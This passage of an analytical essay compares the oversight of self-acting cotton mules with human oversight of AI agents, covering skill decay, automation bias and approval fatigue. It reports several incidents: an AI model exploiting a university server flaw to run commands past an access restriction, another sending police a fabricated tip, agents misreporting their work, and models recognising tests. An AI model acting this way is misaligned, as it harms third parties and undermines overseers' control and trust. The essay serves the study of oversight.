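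The Polish figures also show how a trial can make AI look better than it is. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients with AI and 22.4 percent without, an apparent benefit of nearly three points. But the rate with AI was three points lower than the doctors' own rate before AI arrived. If using AI does make doctors worse when they work without it, any trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. Researchers need a measurement from before AI arrived to find out what a hospital has gained, and they also need to test doctors without AI afterwards to find out what it has lost.

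### What the mule can add

Neither measurement is known to exist for the mule. The ideal evidence would be a mill's record of one man's output and waste on a hand mule before and after several years on a self-actor. Some men may well have switched and returned in this way while both machines were in use. Even with such a record, a man who returned to a longer mule or a finer count might have spoiled more yarn without having lost any skill, just as the Polish doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they had different patients.

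A former hand spinner on a self-actor no longer practised turning the fly-wheel, but he still worked the faller by hand at the start of each set of cops and watched for tight and slack threads. We can guess from the research on pilots that he would probably have remembered the movements of winding for many years, but that his timing would have suffered first. The loss of timing would have mattered most on fine yarn.

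A minder who lost much of the hand spinner's touch could probably still have overseen the mule well, provided he kept the knowledge needed to diagnose it. A pilot may have to fly by hand at any moment because the autopilot can fail in mid-air, but a minder could stop the mule when the winding went wrong. He then had to work out which setting was at fault and change it, and he did not need to wind several hundred threads by hand in the meantime.

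The self-actor's defects gave its minder regular practice in controlling it. Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience in controlling a process and thinking about it during their normal work, and a minder whose governing motion often slipped was in much the same position. Better governing motions would have left him with fewer faults to learn from. Bainbridge expected the same loss of practice in modern plants, and concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

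## Loss of attention: why a skilled overseer can still miss a failure

Practice maintains a skill, but an overseer also has to be using the skill when the machine fails. Suppose a reviewer approves a change to a program, and the new code deletes customer records. She may no longer be able to read such code, or she may have barely looked at it. She needs practice if she has lost the skill, but practice won't help much if she wasn't paying attention. In that case, her employer should ask how long her shifts are and how many changes she has to approve in each one.

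The employer could find out by showing her the faulty line and asking what it does. If she sees the problem at once, she can still read the code. The test is imperfect because knowing where to look is also part of a reviewer's skill, and she has been shown where to look. Gan and Gan also distinguish reviewers who have not followed what the system is currently doing from those who defer to it, though both may still have their skill.

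### Vigilance, automation bias and the lost picture

People who watch for a rare signal get worse at detecting it as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), detection also falls as the signal becomes rarer. Bainbridge, drawing on experiments from around 1950, wrote that about half an hour is the longest even a highly motivated person can watch a display on which very little happens.

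A watcher may miss more signals because she has become worse at telling them from the background or more reluctant to report them. Reluctance can be sensible when signals are rare. Suppose one item in a thousand is faulty, and an inspector catches every faulty item but also wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones. For every thousand items, she will raise about 21 flags, 20 of them false alarms. After a few weeks of this, most people would start letting doubtful items through.

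Overseers can also miss failures without having lost any skill, because they come to rely on a machine that usually works. Complacency means checking such a machine too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag for the same reason. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on both in 2010. According to Gan and Gan's summary of the review, people with an imperfect aid overlooked problems it didn't flag and followed its advice when it was wrong. Experts did this too, and neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

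In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions using specialists' rules. When the system failed, people who had a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. How much control people had kept while the system was working strongly affected how much of that grasp they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information.

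The 2022 paper *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* cites Endsley and Kiris for the finding that passive watchers stay aware of basic facts but understand less of what those facts mean. Someone in the driver's seat of a self-driving car, for example, might know the car's speed without having worked out that the lorry ahead is about to pull across.

The word "loop" causes some confusion. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that Endsley and Kiris were mainly writing about an information loop rather than a control loop. If an AI agent needs a person's approval for every step, that person is in the control loop but may have no idea what the agent is doing.

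The 1995 experiment also tested only part of an overseer's job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues distinguish handover, where a person takes over from a failing system, from error detection, where a person has to recognise that the output is wrong. Endsley and Kiris measured how quickly people coped after a failure, but someone reviewing an AI system's work often has to notice the failure first.

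### How developers watch coding agents

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Most were experienced programmers, and twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was working. Instead, they set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent and reviewed the finished code. The researchers suspect that the developers rarely watched because they gave their agents small tasks, which left little to see.

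The developers took several shortcuts when reviewing. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the files and the agent's summary for anything odd. When working with something unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature written in it after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

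The Go developer who read every line was paying attention but may have lacked the skill to judge the code, whereas an expert who skims has the skill and isn't fully using it. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. That is reasonable, and checking tests instead of code can work well if the tests are good. But interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through.

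### Approving by habit

Many agents stop to ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of these prompts. It says the prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

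A high approval rate does not prove that anyone is careless. If 999 of every 1,000 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent. To find out whether people are reading the prompts, someone has to show them a dangerous one.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, caught it. The rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

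Skill decay can't explain that fall, because people don't forget what a dangerous command looks like within one session. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start.

Fatigue also can't explain why five out of six testers missed the command early on. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared, since they were working in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. Developers might well do better on their own code. Anthropic was also using the result to promote an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

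The company's usage data suggest that people can still refuse an agent's requests. Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, but only 3 percent of its requests for permission. Users can reject a plan simply because they would prefer a different one, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance. Still, a plan gives the user something to think about, while most permission prompts are for routine commands.

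Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that care in one part of the job didn't carry over to another. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the other developers it was 67 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. A developer can read finished code closely and still miss a command that leaks a password, because the command may leave no trace in the code.

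Knowing about the risks didn't help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review. The survey relies on developers' own accounts of their habits and can't show that awareness makes anyone careless, but the result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that instructions had not prevented automation bias.

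### Experiments with faulty AI work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

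They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory minimum, but in 23 of these it was too general to be much use. They reran the example they had been given, for instance, or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code for totalling a customer's charges ignored refunds. A participant could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. In five cases, participants produced a result that revealed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

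Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, these figures are rough, but they support the assumption that a good overseer needs skill in the work itself. Even the advanced programmers, though, failed to fix more than four in ten of the defects.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They had fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in those tasks, and they fixed 51 percent in the last three. They can't have become much better programmers in that time, so many of the early misses probably came from how they checked. One participant said the results suggested there "might be a trap in the questions".

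The alertness that follows a visible failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with twelve participants each, in which giving people a better view of an agent's work did not solve the problem. In the first, people supervised an agent that used a web browser. One participant believed the agent's log entry that it had added three items to a shopping basket, although the browser showed only two. Another task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

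The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

An overseer who tries to check everything may also struggle. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check each one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

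### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine loss of attention and loss of skill in one argument. An agent produces more than its overseer can read and asks for approval so often that the overseer stops reading. The overseer loses track of what the agent is doing and, because the agent now does the thinking, gets less practice at weighing evidence and spotting what looks wrong. This leaves the overseer badly prepared to step in, which is the irony Bainbridge described.

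They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval, so if tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward smooth explanations and easily skimmed plans, making the next system harder to oversee.

This position paper contains no original measurements of these effects. It relies on research into older kinds of automation, developers' complaints about their own attention, and studies of people using AI. One source is the interview study of 17 developers, which shares an author, Samir Passi, with this paper. Another is an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were using AI to do a task rather than overseeing it, and the experiment did not test whether they had become worse at catching errors.

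The evidence is better for a short-term effect than for a lasting one. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, as Mitchell and colleagues would expect. But in Dissanayake's experiment, participants' experience with agents had no detectable relation to how many silent defects they fixed. If months of working with agents made people worse overseers, the heaviest users should have fixed fewer. With only 36 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. To test for a lasting effect directly, researchers would have to give the same overseers planted errors over many months and compare them with people who still did the work themselves. The colonoscopy studies come closest to this, but their results conflict.

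Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The improvement in Dissanayake's second round suggests that people can adapt quickly, but somebody had told the people in that round what they had missed. In ordinary work, a silent defect may go unnoticed for months, or forever.

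### What kept the minder's attention

Threads on a large mule broke about every ten seconds, which kept the minder and his piecers moving along the machine with their eyes on the yarn. They never had to watch a display on which nothing happened. Faults in the winding also showed in the yarn, so mending threads kept them close to where they would see such faults.

Frequent interruptions were not enough by themselves to keep minders attentive, since people click through permission prompts, which are also frequent. A broken thread was always a real fault, and a minder who ignored it would still see it a minute later. Permission prompts are nearly always false alarms, which the user clears with the same click each time.

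Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts a day, and one in a thousand is dangerous. A dangerous prompt will appear about once every ten working days. If the developer catches 13.6 percent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, about fifteen weeks will pass between catches. Hardly anything in those weeks would remind the developer why the prompts are worth reading.

The minder's advantage applied only to faults he could see. He could see a broken thread, much as a programmer can see that code has failed its tests, but a cop wound too softly at the nose could look finished when it left the spinning room, like code with a silent defect. Wu and colleagues note that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, so mending threads may even have made such faults easier to miss.

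## Loss of training: how new overseers learn the work

Even an alert overseer can miss a fault if he never learned what one looks like. Some of the first minders had been hand spinners and brought that knowledge with them. Their successors had to learn it in rooms where nobody wound yarn by hand any more, and most learned it as piecers.

### Piecing as an apprenticeship

A boy usually started as the little piecer on a pair of mules and later became the big piecer. At first he learned to join broken threads while the carriage moved, which a description quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Piecers in the Textile Industry* calls "an art of its own". He also cleaned the machine and took off the finished cops. He worked a few steps from the minder all day, so he saw which faults made the minder stop the mule and what the minder then adjusted.

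Chapman thought that an observant piecer could learn to spin within a few years without much deliberate teaching, especially on a self-actor. In many cases, he thought, the big piecer was roughly as efficient as the minder. Piecers often waited much longer for a pair of mules than they took to learn the work. Chapman blamed this on the union, which insisted on one well-paid minder and two or three badly paid assistants, although the work might have suited a short apprenticeship and a moderate wage.

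In the 1890s the trade had no fixed term of service. A man became a minder when he could persuade an employer to trust him with a pair of mules. Most piecers never managed it, because the trade employed two piecers to each minder, about ten times as many as it needed to replace its minders. In a made-up example, if a minder kept his mules for 25 years and the average piecer stayed for five, ten piecers would leave the job for every minder who did. The Bolton union encouraged mills to employ girls as piecers. Girls could not become minders, so they supplied the extra labour that longer mules needed without adding to the number of piecers waiting for a minder's job.

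Some employers shortened the queue by dismissing ageing minders and promoting piecers in their prime. The Bolton union responded by forbidding its members to give "any assistance" to a piecer starting as a minder at a mill that filled fewer than half its vacancies with experienced men. The ban would have had little force if new minders could manage alone. It suggests that even a good piecer still had things to learn from other minders in his first weeks, although "assistance" may have meant help with the work as much as advice.

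Employers also tried other ways of dividing the job. In the Leigh district, some mills put two workers in joint charge of a pair of mules and split the pay between them, and a strike in 1883 failed to stop this. In Glasgow, after the spinners' union collapsed in 1837, mills put women on the mules and paid a supervisor well to control three or four pairs. Both systems survived for decades, so evidently many people besides the established minders could do much of the work. Chapman does not say whether the Glasgow women, who earned less than the supervisor, also knew less about the work.

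### What only a hand mule taught

To become a spinner, a piecer on a hand mule had to learn to wind by hand, a skill Chapman described as a set of delicate reactions, rapidly repeated. A piecer on a self-actor could watch the mechanism make the same movements, but he could practise only the cruder handling of the faller at the start of each set of cops, so he never learned how hard to turn the wheel as the threads tightened.

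A minder who trained on the self-actor could still learn what tight and slack threads looked like, and that he should move the nut outwards when they were tight. He could also learn how his particular pair of mules behaved, which he could not have learned on a hand mule. He could therefore learn most of what he needed to correct a self-actor by working on one.

The people overseeing automated plants in 1983 had often run them by hand before. Bainbridge warned that year that the plants were relying on skills that later generations of operators could not be expected to have. If so, the early years of automation are misleading. A company whose new system runs well for twenty years may credit the technology, though the results also depended on the skills of overseers who are about to retire.

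The mule gives us a longer record than Bainbridge had. Hand mules had almost disappeared from coarse and medium spinning by 1860. A boy who began piecing in that branch at 12 in 1865 would have been 47 in 1900, so by then few minders on coarse yarn can ever have worked a hand mule. Mills kept training minders on self-actors well into the twentieth century.

Bainbridge was right that later generations would lack the manual skill, at least for winding, but there is no sign that this made them worse overseers. Employers complained about minders' wages and their union, but neither Chapman nor the historians of the trade describe a decline in competence as the hand spinners died out. This is only moderately reassuring, because machine makers were improving the self-actor over the same period, and a better governing motion could have compensated for less capable minders without anyone noticing.

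Something similar happened in engineering shops, with a less certain result. By the 1890s a boy could start by minding a simple drilling machine and move on to slightly harder machines until he could work as a turner or fitter, without serving an apprenticeship. Contemporaries argued about whether such men became good all-round mechanics, and whether most boys got beyond routine work.

Bainbridge's warning should therefore be most serious where oversight needs a skill that people can learn only by doing the work by hand. The mule was a mild case because it went wrong often and visibly, and the learner spent years beside someone who understood its faults.

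### Learning a programming library with AI

Programmers are a harder case because the AI can do the tasks beginners learn from. Mitchell and colleagues worry that people who use agents for unfamiliar work may never build the basic skills they need to oversee it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this worry on a small scale in a randomised experiment.

Fifty-two software engineers, most of them junior, took part in the experiment. All had used Python at least weekly for over a year, and none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. After a warm-up, each participant had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, using written instructions and starter code. One group had an AI assistant in a sidebar that could write the correct code on request, and the other group had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. They knew the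 quiz was coming but had been encouraged to work as fast as they could.

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The gap was largest on debugging, or finding out why code fails. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up most of the time it might have saved them.

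Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group's screens and sorted the participants by how they had used the assistant.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
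| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent on the quiz, slightly more than the people who had no AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33 percent. The loss was concentrated among people who relied on the assistant instead of thinking the problem through. Those who relied on it for debugging were the slowest and had the lowest quiz scores.

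Participants chose their own way of working, and more capable or more curious engineers may have been likelier to ask about concepts, so the low scorers might not have scored higher by asking better questions. The 86 percent in the top row comes from two people. Researchers would have to assign the methods at random to separate the effect of the method from that of the person.

The debugging result is more informative. Engineers without AI ran into more errors, including errors in using Trio, and had to fix them alone. Anthropic suggests that this is how they became better at debugging. A piecer on an unreliable self-actor learned in much the same way, by watching somebody fix its faults. An assistant that prevents or fixes a beginner's mistakes also removes some of the best opportunities to learn.

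A programmer who has half-learned one library can read up on the rest when it matters. The bigger danger is that someone who works this way with every library for three years never learns to trace an error at all. The experiment could not show whether that happens, because its quiz came minutes after a 35-minute task.

### Other experiments on learning with AI

A larger experiment in school mathematics found a similar effect. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practiced with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot designed to give hints and not answers, or no AI. Both AI groups solved more of the practice problems than the group without AI. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practiced without AI, while those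 who had used the hint-giving version scored about the same.

AI built for teaching can also teach well. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, found that Harvard physics students learned more, in less time, from an AI tutor made for their course than from a class on the same material. However, they did not compare the tutor with letting students struggle through the problems alone.

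In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used a purpose-built learning tool gained a little over half a standard deviation more than learners with a plain AI assistant. Their advantage over learners who used a language model set up to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also concludes that the design of the interaction matters heavily. It finds that in controlled experiments generally, AI often improves the work people do with it while leaving their later unaided ability unchanged or reduced.

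Learners may also acquire a flawed skill that looks like genuine learning, which Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call mis-skilling in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training. They cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation. The students' confidence also stopped matching how often they were right. The experiment covered only one encounter with AI, so it doesn't show whether students go on making the same mistake.

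Beginners are poor judges of their own progress even without AI. Tsim and colleagues describe a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95 percent overestimated how well they had done. A junior employee may be right that AI is teaching her a lot, but her supervisor should check by giving her a task to do without it.

Companies may be able to train overseers without keeping the old junior work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 review in which medical simulation combined with deliberate practice produced better results than traditional clinical training for specific skills. A company could likewise have its new programmers diagnose faulty code for some hours a week. Gan and Gan caution that designed exercises may not cover the range of cases that come up in ordinary work, and that counting the hours spent on a course does not show that anyone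 learned from it.

### The supply of junior jobs

A mill trained its future minders at almost no extra cost. Threads kept breaking, and the boys who joined them learned the trade while doing work the mill needed anyway. New machinery did not quickly remove such jobs. *The Career Progression of Child Labourers in the English Cotton Industry, 1834-1857*, which traces workers through the wage books of Quarry Bank Mill near Manchester, finds that changes in technology moved many children to other jobs in the factory without reducing the need for their labour.

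Junior programmers have traditionally learned by making small fixes and building routine features, which a coding agent can now do. If a software company wants trained reviewers in ten years, it may have to pay beginners to do work it could get more cheaply from the agent. A competitor can hire them away once they are useful, so each company has a reason to leave the training to others, even if all of them would be better off with more trained people.

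Employment figures give some support to the fear that entry-level jobs are disappearing. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Evidence from France and Canada is weaker. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young people's hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, accounts for at least part of the decline.

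Even if AI caused the whole American gap, oversight skill would not necessarily have been lost. Most of today's reviewers trained before these systems existed, and a shortage of 23-year-olds now would reduce the number of experienced reviewers only years later. Whether it did would depend on how many beginners the occupation had been training. The mule rooms trained about ten piecers for every vacancy, so they could have lost 19 percent of them and still had about eight candidates for each vacancy. Nobody has a comparable figure for software, and the number of reviewers it will need is just as uncertain.

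Steady employment would not be reassuring either, because a company could hire as many graduates as ever but have them only approve an agent's code, without the training that earlier graduates got. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* makes the related point that records of AI use are much better at showing how people apply the skills they already have than whether they are forming new ones.

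A company could test this directly and fairly simply. It could keep a set of programs with known faults and ask each year's recruits, after two years in the job, to look for the faults without AI. If later recruits found fewer, and the company had not changed whom it hired, it would have good evidence that the job had stopped teaching them.

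## Where learned systems differ from the mule

A boy who had never wound yarn by hand could grow up to oversee a self-acting mule well. The machine often went wrong, usually in ways he could see, and its faults changed little from year to year. A learned system's faults may be rare, hard to see, and different from one year to the next. Other differences make poor oversight of a learned system less dangerous, so each difference needs to be weighed separately.

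### Errors that look right

Slack yarn curled into snarls and tight yarn broke, and a minder could notice both without looking for them. A language model has learned from text that people wrote, so even its mistakes usually read like something a person would write.

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site that takes tips from the public. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, which included "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of the killer.

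A reader couldn't detect the error from that sentence alone. A detective could have caught it by looking for the description and finding none. The other obvious check was to ring the witness, but Claude had left the name and contact fields empty.

The tip did little harm because the site flagged it as spam and it never reached the centre that vets tips. But Anthropic did not discover what had happened until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

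The case is evidence of how long an error can last when nothing about it attracts attention. A mule that wound too tightly, by contrast, began to break threads within a few strokes, and somebody had to mend them. The case doesn't prove that the tip would have fooled a skilled reviewer, because the police did not say that anyone had read it and believed it. Anthropic thought Claude had only been producing example content and had not been trying to mislead anyone. If that is right, a model can produce a convincing falsehood without meaning to deceive, and an overseer who looked only for signs of bad intent would have missed this one.

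An overseer may also depend on an agent's own account of its work. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that misreport what software returned to them, or whose reports conceal failures. They also cite research in which people took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. A minder didn't have this problem because he looked at the yarn itself.

Plausible errors therefore increase the danger, but by less than the comparison with snarled yarn suggests. Some AI errors are as obvious as a broken thread, such as a program that crashes when run. The mule also had a hidden fault, the cop that was too soft at the nose.

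Computers also keep records that mills never had. In late September Anthropic could still recover exactly what Claude had typed in July. A weaver with a tangled cop could not find out which strokes of which mule had caused it. A late discovery is therefore more useful with AI than it was in cotton spinning, as long as someone can still undo the damage.

### Faults nobody has seen before

Most faults on a self-actor could be listed on one page. Threads broke, the governing motion slipped, the cop bottom wound too tightly or too loosely, and the nose came out soft. A minder with a few years' experience had probably seen nearly all of these faults.

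Nobody can write such a page for an AI agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work out their own steps in many different uses, so no one can list every possible sequence of actions and failures beforehand. Testing every step of a long task also costs much more than testing single answers, and most companies that use agents can't afford to do it thoroughly.

The false tip was one of several incidents Anthropic disclosed on the same day. In another, Claude Mythos Preview was doing a scientific analysis and could not reach a tool it needed on a university's website. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, and used it to copy the script's own code. It then found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands on the server. A scientist overseeing the analysis might have checked the statistics carefully without thinking to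 check whether the model had run commands on the university's server.

New failures can still have a familiar pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms and getting round a fee or an access restriction. It attributes most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. An overseer who knows this can watch most closely when an agent meets an obstacle, much as a minder watched most closely while the cop bottom was forming. Anthropic has also built software that blocked all of these incidents when tested on them, but the test was easy to pass because the company already knew what to block.

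A minder could keep the same pair of mules for decades and learn their peculiarities. But a supplier can replace an AI model overnight, and what a reviewer has learned about how the old model behaved may then be out of date.

Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 100 of every 1,000 changes to a program, and a reviewer who knows the kinds it usually makes catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. A new version makes only 40 mistakes, but they are of unfamiliar kinds and the reviewer catches half. Twenty still get through, so the company is no safer even though the model is much better. If the new version had made 30 mistakes and the reviewer had still caught only half, 15 would have got through and the company would have been safer. Frequent new versions therefore make each mistake more likely to get through, but whether they make the whole system more dangerous depends on how fast the number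 of mistakes falls.

Copies of a model also share their faults. Each mule had its own settings, so a bad adjustment spoiled the yarn on one machine, whereas a flaw in a model can affect all its users on the same day. But a company can also correct a model for everyone, while a minder who cured a soft nose cured it on only one pair of mules.

A mule also could not respond to being watched. Current models often recognise when they are being tested, as Anthropic reported of Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025), so their good behaviour in a test is less reassuring.

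### When the overseer never had the skill

Roberts mechanised a job that hand spinners could already do, so many people in the trade knew what good winding looked like and could tell when a quadrant wound badly. An AI system may do work that its overseer could never have done, in which case the overseer has no earlier skill in that work to lose.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in the journal *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that works through a case step by step. Several simulated doctors each suggest a diagnosis. The system then weighs the cost and likely value of further tests, compares the suggestions and settles on an answer.

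Microsoft tested the system on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Park (2026) reported in *Better than a doctor*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24, that the system was right in 83 percent of them. Doctors were right in 22 percent without reference materials and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency admissions, the system scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent.

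Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Park relays an objection from TechCrunch that the doctors in the study were internists and general practitioners, whereas hospitals normally give cases this hard to specialists or teams. Others in the hospital may therefore have the skill to check the system, and the study doesn't show that it is better than all of them. But a hospital that asked a generalist to do the checking could be relying on someone less accurate than the system.

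Of 100 cases like the ones from the journal, the AI gets 83 right and 17 wrong. If the doctor who oversees it corrects 36 percent of its errors, the same as the doctors' success rate on the cases as a whole, she adds about six correct diagnoses. That rate is probably generous, since the cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be harder than average. But if she also wrongly overrules the AI in more than six of the 83 cases it got right, her patients would get more correct diagnoses from the AI alone.

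That standard is demanding. Working alone, she would reach the right diagnosis in only 36 of the 100 cases, so she would miss it in at least 47 of the 83 that the AI got right. She would have to accept the AI's diagnosis over her own in at least 41 of those 47, and still keep her own when the AI was wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce errors, and this is one way a competent, conscientious doctor could introduce them.

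More practice at ordinary diagnosis wouldn't help her much. Skill decay is a problem for an overseer who used to be good enough, but these doctors were already in practice. If the figures also apply outside the study, the hospital would have to give her a different way of checking or find a better-qualified overseer.

The difference between the AI and the mule reduces the danger to patients in one respect. In 100 such cases, the AI alone would misdiagnose 17 patients and the generalist alone would misdiagnose 64. But the AI's errors are harder for a person to catch. The consultations were also simulated from past cases. Microsoft has started research with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Real patients may be vague about their symptoms, and doctors know things about them that no written case includes.

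The doctor may never have thought of a rare infection, but once the AI suggests it, she can order a test to confirm it or rule it out. Where such a test exists, checking an answer takes less skill than finding it.

### Checking a proof without being able to write it

For example, finding two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can check that 89 × 97 is an answer.

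A proof checker does something similar for mathematics. Lean, a widely used one, is a programming language in which people write exact mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from what came before by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. It applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. A mathematician can therefore rely on a proof that she could not have written and perhaps can't follow.

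She still has to read the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem she had in mind, for instance because a definition leaves out an awkward case. Lean also lets an author add new assumptions or leave a gap marked as unproved. It can list the assumptions behind a finished proof, but she has to ask for the list and judge whether the assumptions are acceptable.

Programmers can use the same method to prove that software meets a specification, a precise statement of what the software should do. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts payments from smallest to largest, and its specification requires only that no payment in the output be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. To exclude such a program, the specification must also require the output to contain the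 same payments as the input, each the same number of times.

The person who writes that specification needs to understand what sorting is for, but doesn't need to know how to write a fast sorting program. This is an exception to the idea that an overseer must be able to do the work. Her job is still demanding, but in a different way, because nobody will check a requirement she leaves out.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, an agent's code for totalling a customer's charges passed the automatic checks but ignored refunds. If someone had written the task's refund requirement into a formal specification, the code would have failed a proof check. A reviewer would not have needed to be alert or especially good at reading code to catch the error, but whoever wrote the specification would have had to remember refunds.

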